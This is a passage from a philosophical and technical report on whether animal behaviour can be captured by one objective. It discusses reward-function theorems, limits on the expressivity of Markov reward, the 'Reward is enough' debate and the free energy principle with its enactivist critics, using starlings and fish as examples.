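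Jaeger and colleagues argue from three main premises. A well-defined problem needs a goal, a set of available actions and a range of possible solutions to search. The world doesn't come divided up in this way, so the organism has to divide it. And the organism can't do this by solving another well-defined problem. If it searched for the set of features that would help it most, it would first need a range of candidate sets, and choosing that range would be a further problem, and so on without end. Organisms do manage to act, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realization is not a computation and that nobody can fully formalise it.

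In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) make the related complaint that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves out how goals form and how an agent comes to be distinct from its environment.

The 2024 argument depends on the regress, which stops if an organism has a list of relevant features that it never had to choose. A bacterium, for example, inherits its receptors. Jaeger and colleagues themselves attribute its ability to tell good from bad to trial and error over countless generations of ancestors. They would add that natural selection does not search a fixed range of possibilities either. But then the regress no longer supports the conclusion by itself, and the argument relies on the claim about evolution that Longo and colleagues made in 2012.

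Even if the regress holds, it would count only against an objective in the mechanistic sense, because no calculation inside the starling could be the source of everything the bird treats as relevant. An observer might still find an objective that fits what the bird does.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim about computation. *Closing the Loop* (2024) accepts that ordinary algorithms cannot fully capture relevance realization, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and ignore unconventional computation. An online review of *Naturalizing relevance realization* also tries to solve the problem of relevance within a computational account. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024, since revised to include work from 2026) goes further and offers a formal model of relevance realization.

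A formal model would not by itself refute Jaeger and colleagues, because they allow that programs can imitate relevance realization and deny only that any program captures all of it. In a note, they discuss the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who diagrammed the organisation of living things and claimed that nobody could compute such a system. Other researchers later simulated it. Jaeger and colleagues respond that Rosen's claim missed the point, and that the real question is whether organisms can be formalised. This makes their position difficult to test, since they can count any successful simulation as a partial imitation.

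*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that better sensors and programs cannot give a robot the investment in its own existence that metabolism gives an organism. This claim is relevant to the normative sense of "describe", and it could be true even if someone could list every possible state of an organism.

### Unlistable and indescribable

A function that nobody could have listed beforehand can still be described. No observer of early lungfish would have predicted swim bladders, but their function is easy to describe now. A fish hovers when its average density equals that of the surrounding water. Fish and water both had densities long before any fish had a swim bladder.

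Longo and colleagues argue that the uses of a part are not just unforeseen but impossible for any procedure to list, because they have no order. But things can be listed without having a natural order. One could in principle list every possible string of English letters and spaces, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. The list would include "crack a coconut with an engine block" whether or not anyone had tried it. We lack a rule for picking the real uses out of the nonsense, but Longo and colleagues do not prove that such a rule is impossible.

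They do reply that new functions may need new words, whose meanings depend on circumstances that don't exist yet. The swim bladder is a poor example, because old words describe it well. "Mortgage" might be a better one, since it would be very hard to explain to someone who had never heard of money or law.

Roli and colleagues compare their conclusions to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as do Jaeger and colleagues. Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But those statements are still ordinary sentences in the system's language, so the list of possible sentences never changes. If the analogy holds, it suggests that nobody can derive everything organisms do from one model, but not that organisms have states that can't be described.

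### Describing the organism atom by atom

Someone could define a fixed set of possible states using variables that stay the same whatever evolves, such as the position and momentum of each atom. An atom has both whether it is part of a lungfish's lung or another fish's swim bladder.

Longo and colleagues object that there has been time for only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements to occur. They calculate that making every possible protein of 200 amino acids would take 10³⁹ times the lifetime of the universe, even if all its particles did nothing else. This shows that history determines which proteins exist. But the possible proteins, including those that have never existed, are easy to specify. With 20 kinds of amino acid and 200 positions, there are 20²⁰⁰ of them, or about 10²⁶⁰. Longo and colleagues themselves point out that glass settles into one of many possible configurations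 as it cools, without any change in its phase space.

Their better objection is that a list of atoms does not show which processes matter to the organism. A beating heart pumps blood and makes a sound, and both are movements of atoms. A biologist has to look at the whole animal to learn that the pumping keeps it alive and the sound does not.

Describing an organism by the positions of its atoms gives a fixed list of states, but doesn't determine what number the objective should assign to each one. A starling contains roughly 10²⁵ atoms and constantly exchanges them with its surroundings. Anyone writing an objective over their positions would first have to use biology to work out which arrangements are healthy starlings, and even then nobody could calculate what the objective predicts.

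### Scoring whole lives

An objective can also assign a number to an entire history instead of adding up rewards for separate states. Suppose an animal can receive 10 sensory signals and make 10 movements. Each step then has 100 possible combinations, so the list of possible 20-step histories is fixed, though it has 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, entries. A crow that uses a twig as a tool for the first time combines pecks and grips it could already make, so its invention is on the list.

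This reply also deals with standards that depend on the past. The same afternoon at the potter's wheel can count for more in a life that includes thirty years of pottery than in one that doesn't, because the objective takes the whole life into account.

One drawback is that the senses and movements have to stay the same. This is roughly true of an adult starling, but not of a lineage in which jaw bones evolved into ear bones.

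The greater problem is with prediction. No complete life happens twice, so an observer learns nothing about a new life from earlier ones unless the objective specifies which features they share. Without that restriction, the objective can reward whatever life the animal led, so we learn nothing about the animal from it.

### Scoring what survives change

A modeller can supply the shared features by choosing variables abstract enough to still apply when the body changes. For example, energy balance, the energy an animal takes in minus what it uses, applies to a fish before and after it develops a swim bladder.

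Suppose, with invented figures, that a fish finds 4 units of food energy an hour at a certain depth but spends 5 units swimming to stay there. It loses 1 unit an hour and does better to leave. If a swim bladder reduces the energy needed to stay there to 1 unit an hour, the fish gains 3 units an hour. An objective defined only in terms of energy then predicts that fish with bladders will feed where the others don't, even if whoever wrote it had never heard of swim bladders. But the prediction depends on measuring how much energy the bladder saves, which nobody can do before bladders exist.

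Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that an organism's most basic goal is to keep producing itself, which it does through every change it survives. This goal is a good candidate for a single objective, but it isn't very informative. For example, we can't use it to predict the depth at which a fish will feed. Energy balance is more informative, but it leaves out salt, predators and the potter's craft.

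Weinbaum and Veitas point out that a universal goal that included every possible goal would be useless, because any action that served some of its parts would work against others. An objective must exclude some goals to favour one action over another.

### Objectives written afterwards

Even if biologists can write an objective only after something new has appeared, it may still predict what happens next. It predicts nothing if they adjust it to fit behaviour already on record. But a biologist who measures the energy a swim bladder saves can predict where the fish will feed until something else changes. Roli and colleagues concede that a model can always be extended to cover behaviour that didn't fit, though they add that the extending would never end. They also note that arithmetic remains perfectly usable despite Gödel's incompleteness theorems, because the statements it can't prove or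 disprove rarely matter in practice.

How much the argument matters for an organism therefore depends on how often new kinds of state arise, compared with how long the objective has to last. Longo and colleagues' cases took long evolution to produce, so they give no reason to doubt that someone could list a starling's states for one winter. People take up new tools and occupations much faster, and a potter who becomes a nurse might enter states missing from a list made a few years earlier. Jaeger and colleagues say that novelty only has to be possible, not frequent, for the future of evolution to resist formalisation. That may be enough to show that no objective will hold forever, but an objective for a starling only has to hold for the bird's lifetime.

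## The formal case that some reward function always fits

Suppose a biologist can list every state a starling will enter during one winter, and everything it can do in each. According to decision theory, if the bird's preferences are also consistent in certain ways, there must be a single objective that matches them, whatever the bird wants.

### Four conditions on preferences

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern stated the basic conditions in the 1940s, in terms of preferences between gambles. A gamble assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, such as a starling finding a worm, a cherry or nothing.

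- *Completeness* means that, of any two gambles, the bird prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity* means that if it likes a worm at least as much as a cherry, and a cherry at least as much as nothing, it likes a worm at least as much as nothing.
- *Independence* means that if it prefers a worm to a cherry, it also prefers a 30% chance of a worm to a 30% chance of a cherry, provided the other 70% brings the same thing in both cases.
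- *Continuity* means that, since a cherry ranks between a worm and nothing, some chance of a worm is exactly as good to the bird as a certain cherry.

If that chance is 60%, we can score a worm as 1, nothing as 0 and a cherry as 0.6. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a bird meeting all four conditions always prefers the gamble with the higher average score. For example, it must prefer a 70% chance of a worm to a guaranteed cherry, and be indifferent between a 50% chance of a cherry and a 30% chance of a worm. Economists call these scores utilities.

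Bowling and colleagues apply this theorem to *histories*, which are finite sequences of what an agent observes and does. If an animal's preferences between gambles on histories meet the four conditions, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward function follows at once. The reward for each new experience t is the utility it adds:

reward for t after h = u(h, then t) − u(h)

But this reward depends on everything that has happened so far. A peck at a cherry today might earn less because of something the bird did last month. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

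### The condition on time

A reward function in the usual sense depends only on the present state and action. Bowling and colleagues show that this requires a fifth condition, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of each. The difference in utility between them may shrink, but only by a factor γ(t) that lies between 0 and 1 and depends on nothing except t:

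u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Now let B be the empty future, in which nothing further happens, and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of t by itself. This is a reward for the present step plus a discounted value for the rest. Bowling and colleagues prove that the implication runs both ways: preferences meet all five conditions if and only if a reward function and discount of this kind represent them.

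Their result also depends on how they interpret goals. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles on histories, and they rank one policy at least as high as another if its histories are at least as good at every length beyond some point. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that preferences can therefore switch back and forth for a long time, provided they eventually settle. It adds that the historical appeal of rewards had more to do with how well they suit computation, and little to do with which goals they can express.

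### Whether an organism has reason to meet the conditions

Transitivity is the easiest condition to justify. A starling that preferred bush B to A, C to B and A to C could fly in circles, burning energy and ending where it began. But it wastes energy this way only if it meets the options in that order. Experiments are needed to find out whether animals do choose transitively.

Completeness is harder to justify. A starling has to do something at every moment, but it never has to rank all possible lives, and natural selection could not have shaped preferences between situations that no starling ever faced. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise a similar difficulty about people in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. This differs from indifference, which is a judgement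 that the two are equally good. An organism probably has reason to have complete preferences only over the options it meets, though this may be enough for an objective that describes its behaviour.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also say that independence rules out goals that are sensitive to risk, but an animal can be sensitive to risk in food without violating independence. Suppose a starling needs 10 units of food to survive the night, and must choose between a certain 8 and an even chance of 16 or nothing. It should gamble, because 8 units means death. This choice is consistent with independence because it maximises the bird's chance of survival.

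A rule such as "get as much food as possible while keeping the daily chance of being killed below 2%" would be a real violation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hedge offers 5 units of food at a 1% risk and a field offers 10 units at a 3% risk. The bird prefers the hedge because the field breaks the limit. Now suppose there is a 50% chance of fog, which would keep the bird in shelter all day with no food and no risk. The field then offers an average of 5 units at a 1.5% risk, and the hedge 2.5 units at 0.5%. Both are within the limit, so the bird now prefers the field, even though the fog affects both options equally. Bowling and colleagues construct a more abstract reversal of this kind. An organism has little reason to follow such a rule, since a 1.9% risk is hardly better for it than a 2.1% risk.

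In some desert plants, only some seeds germinate after rain. Suppose a germinating seed leaves 4 seeds in a wet year and 0.1 in a dry one, while a dormant seed survives. Over one wet year and one dry year, a lineage whose seeds all germinate shrinks to 0.4 times its size, and one whose seeds are all dormant stays the same size. If half germinate each year, the lineage grows to about 1.4 times its size. The mixture does better than either pure strategy, but independence rules out preferring a gamble to both of the options it mixes. The conflict disappears if we score the lineage instead of the single seed and treat "germinate half" as a separate option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) similarly applies independence only to chance in the environment, so an agent can still value randomness in its own choices.

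Continuity fails if one need has absolute priority over another. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) cites *lexicographic* orderings, which compare options on one need and use the next only to break ties. In general, no single number can represent such an ordering. But a starling that gave safety absolute priority over food would refuse any meal that raised its risk by even one in a billion, and starve. Organisms therefore have good reason to satisfy continuity.

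Bodies most obviously break the condition on time. A starling that usually prefers a worm to water may prefer water after eating something salty. Here, putting the same experience before both options reverses the preference, which no factor between 0 and 1 can describe. As with a person's need for water in cool weather, the modeller can fix this by adding a variable to the state, in this case the salt in the bird's blood. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) starts with preferences that depend on the whole past and uses them as the basis for reducing that past to a smaller state. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on the modeller's choice of state as well as on the organism.

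These theorems have two further limits. First, Bowling and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of observations and actions, so their result does not rebut the argument from historical change. Second, they start from preferences, which a starling cannot report. Psychologists have found many ways in which people violate the four basic conditions, and Bowling and colleagues reply that people can have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. That reply is fair for a person who can say what the goal is, but most of the evidence about a starling's goal is its behaviour, so an observer could dismiss any choice that violates the conditions as a mistake.

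### A goal that no reward on states and actions expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a case in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* where a step-by-step reward fails. There are two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are exactly those that choose different actions in the two states.

Imagine a starling that feeds once in the morning and once in the evening, each time at a north or a south feeder. A hawk sees where it feeds in the morning and waits there in the evening. The acceptable policies are then north–south and south–north. Write m for the morning reward and e for the evening reward. Whatever numbers we choose,

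[m(north) + e(south)] + [m(south) + e(north)] = [m(north) + e(north)] + [m(south) + e(south)]

The left side adds the scores of the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the scores of the two unacceptable ones. Since the sums are equal, the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, both feeders are optimal in the morning and in the evening, so every combination is optimal, including the two unacceptable ones.

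Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker demand, that acceptable policies must score higher than unacceptable ones but may differ in score from each other. This helps in some cases. For example, if south–south were the only unacceptable policy, a reward of 1 for each visit to the north feeder would give the four policies scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. The weaker demand does not help in the case of the starling with the hawk.

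Abel and colleagues tested how common such failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no fitting reward function, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. The hawk case is therefore not a rare exception, although we can learn little about animals' goals from random sets of policies.

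The case doesn't contradict the theorem, because it violates the theorem's condition about time. Which feeder is better in the evening depends on where the bird fed in the morning. If the state includes the morning's feeder, a reward of 1 for visiting the other feeder in the evening makes exactly the two acceptable policies optimal.

### Several rewards at once

Another solution keeps the original two states and uses more than one reward. One reward is +1 for each visit to the south feeder, and another is −1. The first must total at least 1 and the second at least −1, so only a policy with exactly one visit meets both requirements. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the original case in the same way. There the agent continues forever with a discount of 0.9, so choosing the second action everywhere scores 10 on the first reward and never choosing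 it scores 0. Miura requires a score between 2 and 8, which only the two mixed policies achieve.

Miura's general result covers deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of acceptable policies and any set of unacceptable ones, provided that no acceptable policy leads to the same discounted pattern of states and actions as an unacceptable one. Reward functions, each with a minimum total, can then be chosen so that every acceptable policy reaches all the minimums and every unacceptable policy misses at least one. This never requires more reward functions than there are unacceptable policies.

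The acceptable policies in this result pass a set of tests and need not maximise anything. The result also doesn't extend to every policy that involves chance. A starling that chose its feeder by coin toss before each visit would average one visit a day to the south feeder and pass both tests, even though it would feed twice at the same place on half its days.

Miura's thresholds resemble the limits of viability. A single objective can represent these thresholds too, by giving 1 to every policy that meets all of them and 0 to every other policy, but this objective is no longer a sum of rewards for separate steps.

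A similar point applies to Vamplew and colleagues' argument that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a bird can choose 10 units of food and 0 of safety, 0 of food and 10 of safety, or 4 of each. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores only 4, so a weighted sum never selects the compromise. But scoring each option by the smaller of its two amounts does select it, and that score is still a single number.

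### The reward that fits any animal

The reward that gives a starling 1 for whatever it does has a general form. Let π(s) be the action an animal takes in state s, and define

r(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

Over n steps the animal collects n, the highest possible total. Any policy that departs from π in a state the animal reaches collects less. If the animal's behaviour depends on its past, the modeller can add the relevant part of the past to the state. The hawk case doesn't contradict this, because it requires a reward that makes two policies optimal and no others, while the starling follows only one policy on any given day.

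This construction fits every possible animal, so no observation could count against the claim that an animal maximises its reward. It fits a healthy starling and a poisoned one equally well, and it also fits a stone, which earns 1 for staying where it is. The modeller has to know the whole policy before writing the reward, and the reward adds no information to it.

An objective becomes informative if it is much shorter than the behaviour it describes. Suppose a model has 960 states, one for each combination of 20 fat levels, 24 hours of the day and whether a hawk is in view. The trivial reward needs an entry for each state. "Stay alive as long as possible", together with a few figures for the risks of starvation and predation, might generate the whole policy. Those figures have to count towards the objective's length, because otherwise a modeller could hide the policy in them.

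A good objective also predicts behaviour in new conditions. In the example at the start of the report, one more hour of feeding lowered the starling's total risk of dying. With three times as many hawks, the same hour would raise that risk from about 6% to about 7%, so the survival objective predicts that the bird will hide. The trivial reward still assigns 1 to feeding, so it predicts that the bird will feed. A modeller could fit a new reward after every change, but Abel and colleagues prove that no single reward may work across several environments, even if the same goal has a fitting reward in each. Fitting a separate reward in each aviary is therefore weaker evidence for a single objective than finding one reward that works in all of them.

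Finally, a good objective correctly predicts the results of interventions, in which an experimenter changes one thing that normally varies with others. A starling's weight and energy reserves usually rise and fall together, so an objective defined by either might fit its feeding equally well. If an experimenter attaches a small weight to the bird, it should eat less if it regulates its total weight, but not if it regulates its reserves. This test is most relevant to the mechanistic sense of "describe". Vamplew and colleagues object for a similar reason to calling a squirrel a maximiser of "survival", because the label doesn't explain how the squirrel's reward works or how to build a signal that would produce the same behaviour.

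### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

Silver and colleagues conjecture that simple rewards can produce intelligence, and their main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a signal of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to play safe when ahead, and the same method developed different skills in chess. The reward is brief and explains why these skills arose, but DeepMind's engineers chose it. AlphaZero therefore shows that a simple objective can produce rich behaviour, but not whether any animal has such an objective.

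TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes Silver and colleagues for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is too harsh about AlphaZero, but it is reasonable about squirrels, because Silver and colleagues name several possible rewards for a squirrel without proposing an observation that would distinguish between them.

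In a paper also called *Reward is not enough*, JPMorgan researcher Vacslav Glukhov argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, so money alone doesn't explain why people innovate. A defender of reward can also count a sense of calling or personal fulfilment as reward. But Glukhov says that once the reward includes everything that might motivate an innovator, nobody can identify what the person is maximising. This problem is serious if the defender adds fulfilment only after seeing who innovates, but less so if a psychologist measures fulfilment beforehand and uses it to predict who will.

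Vamplew and colleagues make the most direct biological objection. They grant that evolution optimises one thing, reproductive fitness, but argue that organisms pursue many, including food, water, social contact and sex. Even salt involves several signals, from the tongue, the gut and the blood. They conclude that a single reward could not combine pain, which demands a response at once, with hunger, which can wait for hours. But a single reward can give pain a large weight now and hunger a weight that grows over the day. Their case for separate signals is stronger as an account of mechanism. An animal that learns about food and water separately can head for water as soon as it becomes thirsty, whereas one that has learned only a combined total would have to learn again.

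Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan take a more moderate view. They want researchers to keep the reward hypothesis but remember that anyone who writes a reward function accepts all five conditions, and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints, logical rules and open-ended goals. The other two dogmas in their title are modelling environments more carefully than agents and treating learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution. They prefer to treat learning as continual adaptation, which suits an organism whose surroundings keep changing.

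Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, develop this suggestion using evolutionary theory. In their view, natural selection keeps whatever meets a *minimal criterion*, survival to reproductive age, rather than pushing organisms towards a known target. If variation is open-ended enough, the survivors will do acceptably well at many things at once, such as flying, seeing and hearing, although no objective for any of these guided the process.

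An objective that gives 1 to every design that passes can represent this criterion, but it doesn't specify which of those designs will appear. A biologist who thinks selection maximises some quantity expects organisms in the same conditions to converge on whatever scores best. One who accepts a minimal criterion expects many different designs to persist, at least where competition doesn't keep raising the standard for survival.

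To apply this to an individual animal, Hamidi and Deacon propose that patterns of brain activity copy themselves, vary and compete, and that this process could give the animal new reward functions during its life. They admit that such mechanisms are hypothetical. If they exist, a modeller would need to describe the process that generates the animal's rewards. Bowling and colleagues' theorem shows when a reward function exists, but it doesn't explain how one arises.

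Hamidi and Deacon don't think evolution can fully explain agency either, because evolution requires organisms that already maintain and reproduce themselves. They look for the explanation in metabolism and in the physics of systems that use energy to stay out of equilibrium, which for an organism means staying alive.

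## Free energy as a single quantity for everything alive

The free energy principle is the most general proposal for a single objective. According to Bogotá's *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, Karl Friston introduced it as a theory of the brain, extended it to all living things in 2013, and by 2019 presented it as a theory of every "thing", in a technical sense of the word. A fish can be alive in only a few of the conditions its body could be in, and a live fish keeps returning to them. The principle holds that we can describe anything that persists in this way as keeping one number small.

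### Surprise

In information theory, the *surprise* of an outcome o is the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprise = −ln p(o)

An outcome that is certain has a surprise of 0, and surprise increases as the outcome becomes less probable. This measure doesn't depend on feeling startled, so even a sleeping fish can be in a state with high surprise.

Suppose a species of fish spends 99% of its time in water and 1% stranded on land (these figures are invented). Being in water then has a surprise of about 0.01, and being on land about 4.6. For a person, the figures would be roughly reversed.

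Over a long period, a system's average surprise equals its *entropy*, which measures how widely the system spreads over its possible states. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston (2019) explain in *A tale of two densities* that this holds only under certain assumptions, mainly that the system has stable features we can measure more than once. A fish that keeps its average surprise low therefore stays within a narrow range of conditions.

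### Free energy as an upper bound on surprise

A fish can't calculate how probable its sensations are, because it would have to consider every possible cause of each one, and there are far too many. *Variational free energy* is a substitute that depends only on what the fish senses and on its internal state.

Write o for a sensation and x for a possible cause of it. Let q(x) be the probability that the fish's internal state assigns to that cause, which amounts to its guess. Let p(o, x) be the probability of the sensation and the cause occurring together according to a *generative model*, a statistical model of how causes produce sensations. Then

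F = Σ q(x) × [ln q(x) − ln p(o, x)] = −ln p(o) + D

where D measures how far the guess is from the best guess the sensation allows. Since D is never negative, free energy is never smaller than surprise, so pushing free energy down also puts a limit on surprise.

Suppose the fish's gills feel dry 90% of the time on land, 0.1% of the time in water, and just under 1% of the time overall. Dry gills then have a surprise of about 4.6. The best guess for a fish with dry gills is a 90% chance that it is on land. If its internal state amounts to a guess of only 10%, its free energy is about 6.4. Improving the guess to 90% lowers its free energy to 4.6, the lowest any guess can reach. To lower it further, the fish has to flip itself back into the water, where wet gills have a surprise of about 0.01.

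Proponents call this combined process of adjusting guesses and acting on the world *active inference*. When an agent plans ahead, it chooses the course of action with the lowest *expected free energy*. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) divide expected free energy into how well the likely sensations match those the agent prefers and how much the agent would learn. Such an agent will sometimes accept more free energy now to explore.

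### Markov blankets and steady states

To say how surprising a fish's state is, we first have to say where the fish ends and the river begins. In the free energy principle, this boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of states that statistically separates inside from outside. If we know the blanket's state, we can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The blanket consists of sensory states, such as signals from the gills and eyes, through which the river affects the fish, and active states, such as tail movements, through which the fish affects the river.

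The probabilities also have to stay constant, or surprise would have no fixed value. The best-known version of the principle therefore assumes that an organism tends towards a *non-equilibrium steady state*. "Steady" means that the probability of finding the organism in each of its states stays constant, even though it keeps moving between them. A starling's mass rises and falls every day, but the bird could spend the same share of its time at each mass in December as in January. "Non-equilibrium" means that the organism needs a flow of energy and materials to maintain this steady state.

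### The dark room

Animals don't look for a dark, silent room and stay there. If they avoid surprise, it seems they should, because nothing unpredictable happens in such a room.

Proponents reply that what is probable depends on the kind of creature. A starling shut in a dark room soon has an empty stomach and falling blood sugar, and live starlings are rarely in that condition for long, so the room is a very surprising place for a starling to be. A blind cave fish spends its whole life in the dark, so a dark pool is where we should expect to find one. Ramstead and colleagues therefore describe the generative model as a model of "what ought to be the case, given the kind of creature that I am".

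Expected free energy gives the starling another reason to leave, because it has more to learn outside. That reason weakens once the bird knows its neighbourhood, so the defence depends mostly on the reply about kinds of creature.

That reply answers the objection, but it also shows that "minimise surprise" is an incomplete instruction, because it doesn't determine whether an animal should enter a dark room until somebody specifies the animal's usual states. Mudskippers, for example, are fish that spend much of their time on mud, out of the water. If we assign a higher probability to their being on land, the principle fits them as well as it fits trout.

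### Whether needs are expectations

The body's needs are a natural way to specify an organism's usual states. Kiverstein and colleagues include blood oxygen, body temperature and the places where an organism lives among the states it keeps returning to. On their account, hunger signals that blood glucose may be about to leave its usual range, and eating prevents this. Some proponents go further and say that the whole generative model is organised around the expectation that the organism will go on existing. Warmth and food matter, in their view, because the organism would not persist without them.

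But a probable state need not be a good one. Starlings with unreliable food may be hungry for much of the winter, and being common does not make hunger good for them. Rare states can also be good. A salmon may spawn only once in its life, and a fever is unusual but can help an animal fight an infection. Bogotá's example of a surprising state is a body temperature of 45ºC, which would probably kill a person. The example works because that temperature is both rare and lethal, but its rarity does not make it lethal.

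Defenders can answer that the probabilities in a generative model needn't record how often things happen. They can stand for what the organism prefers, so that a salmon "expects" to spawn even if it never has. This deals with the counterexamples, but it makes surprise very easy to apply. Take any scores u(o) for a finite list of outcomes, and define

p(o) = e^u(o) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

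surprise = ln Z − u(o)

so the outcome with the highest score always has the lowest surprise. If a starling scores a worm as 2, a cherry as 1 and nothing as 0, the probabilities come to about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the surprises to about 0.4, 1.4 and 2.4. We have written the bird's preferences in a different notation. If nothing limits the choice of scores, this part of the principle has the same weakness as the reward that gives an animal 1 for whatever it does.

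The free energy principle can therefore represent an animal's needs as expectations, but only if a biologist first finds out what those needs are.

### The enactivist critique

Many proponents of the free energy principle have presented it as compatible with enactivism, or as a mathematical improvement on enactivism. Both describe organisms as systems that maintain themselves by acting on their surroundings. In 2022, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that this resemblance is mostly superficial, and they criticized the two assumptions that give surprise a definite value.

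The critics mainly object to the idea that organisms remain in a steady state. A system in a steady state has the same probabilities of being in each of its possible states tomorrow as it has today. If something disturbs it, it returns to those probabilities, and the effect of the disturbance eventually disappears. On the critics' reading, an adaptive organism averts danger by changing its own dynamics, for example by altering how it interacts with its environment or what constrains its behaviour. An infant who learns to walk does not go back to its old pattern of crawling. An organism that is adaptive in this sense can't also remain in a steady state.

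The critics also consider the possible reply that a whole life is one large steady state, and that learning or growing up is a switch between smaller regimes inside it. They object that these switches would then have to recur at constant rates, which may be true of routine activities such as getting up and going to bed, but not of learning to drive.

This argument is convincing about learning and growth but seems too strong about adaptivity in general. A bacterium swimming towards sugar changes how often it tumbles, but it could do this all day with the same overall proportions of running and tumbling. If the modeller counts the tumbling rate as part of the bacterium's state, the larger system's dynamics need not change. The steady-state assumption fails for one-way changes, such as metamorphosis, ageing and learning a skill, and strictly speaking, a mortal animal never settles into a permanent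 state before death.

The critics also dispute the idea that a Markov blanket captures what enactivists mean by a self-producing system. A crystal growing in a solution organises itself and keeps its shape, but it isn't autopoietic because it doesn't keep regenerating the processes that formed it. A cell makes its own membrane, whereas a Markov blanket is in the model because the modeller assumed it. Some influences also seem to get past any blanket. Ionising radiation can damage molecules deep inside a cell without first acting on the cell's senses, and some bacteria fight viruses with defences that work entirely inside the cell. Operational closure allows for this because it doesn't require every outside influence to pass through an interface.

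Of these two objections, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer call the conflict between steady states and history an *incompatibility*, meaning that one side would have to give up a basic assumption to resolve it. They call the problem with Markov blankets at least a *challenge*, which further work might meet, since much depends on how each side defines "internal" and "external". They say they have no impossibility proof, and that models based on free energy can be useful tools for analysing particular data.

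### Replies from active inference

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that adaptivity involves the kind of change the critics describe. They reply that the free energy principle covers two very different sorts of system. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam will synchronize, and we can describe each as inferring the other's motion. Kiverstein and colleagues call this *mere active inference*. Neither pendulum can act to change its situation, and their past doesn't affect how they swing. In *adaptive active inference*, a system chooses between courses of action by comparing their expected free energy, and it has to balance getting what it prefers against learning more.

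Kiverstein and colleagues argue that keeping this balance requires *metastable* dynamics, in which a system moves between patterns of activity without settling permanently into any of them. Such a system can reorganise itself as it explores. This is plausible for brains, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who want to know how new possibilities arise. Metastability explains how a system avoids getting stuck, but a person could move between the same ten habits for years without acquiring an eleventh. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models their argument calls for.

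Kiverstein and colleagues illustrate adaptive active inference with a bacterium simulated by Tschantz and colleagues. It chose between running and tumbling by weighing preferred sensations against what it could learn, and it reproduced at least some of the movement towards food seen in real bacteria. Kiverstein and colleagues count this as a minimal form of agency, but also raise the objection that the program has no body to maintain and may model autonomy without having any.

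To connect the principle more closely with enactivism, they use *sensorimotor autonomy*, their term for habits that sustain one another. They propose giving each process in such a network its own Markov blanket. One process enables another if its active states keep the other's sensory states probable. For the potter, daily practice would keep the feel of the clay within its usual range, and that feel would support further practice. This is an attractive way to write down mutual dependence, but so far they have only sketched it in words.

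Kiverstein and colleagues' most general reply is that the model is an idealisation, and they think it is a fallacy to demand that organisms have every property of it. Physicists likewise use frictionless planes to describe real slopes. An organism might break the steady-state assumption for a while and still fit it on average. They give the same reply to Aguilera and colleagues, who had argued that the mathematics holds only when agent and environment affect each other symmetrically, which would rule out the interactional asymmetry that enactivists require of an agent.

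The appeal to idealisation is reasonable for a starling in one winter. But physicists know roughly when they can ignore friction, while biologists can't work out from the free energy principle alone when they can ignore history. The 2022 critique already makes this point. If the principle works only where steady states are a good approximation, some other theory has to identify those cases, and the principle is no longer universal.

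Ramstead and colleagues had earlier defended the principle against a different complaint, that it treats the organism as a brain building a picture of the world. In their view, an organism's internal states encode its current guess about what is causing its sensations, but the generative model is implicit in how the whole organism behaves, not stored in any part of the brain. They therefore call active inference *enactive inference*.

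This reading brings the two approaches closer together, but it makes free energy harder to defend as an objective in the mechanistic sense. Free energy has a value only relative to a generative model. If that model exists only in the pattern of an organism's behaviour, the organism can't consult it to decide what to do. Ramstead and colleagues claim that free energy has real physical effects if an organism embodies the belief that its actions minimise free energy and can select its actions accordingly. Experiments would have to determine whether any animal meets that condition.

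### What separates an organism from a pebble

The principle's generality causes a further problem. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) shows that a pebble on a beach meets the usual description. It has an inside and an outside, pressure and temperature at its surface can serve as its sensory states, and the heat it gives off can serve as an active state. It also persists, so we can say it minimises free energy. If the principle is true of pebbles, it is hard to see what it tells us about life.

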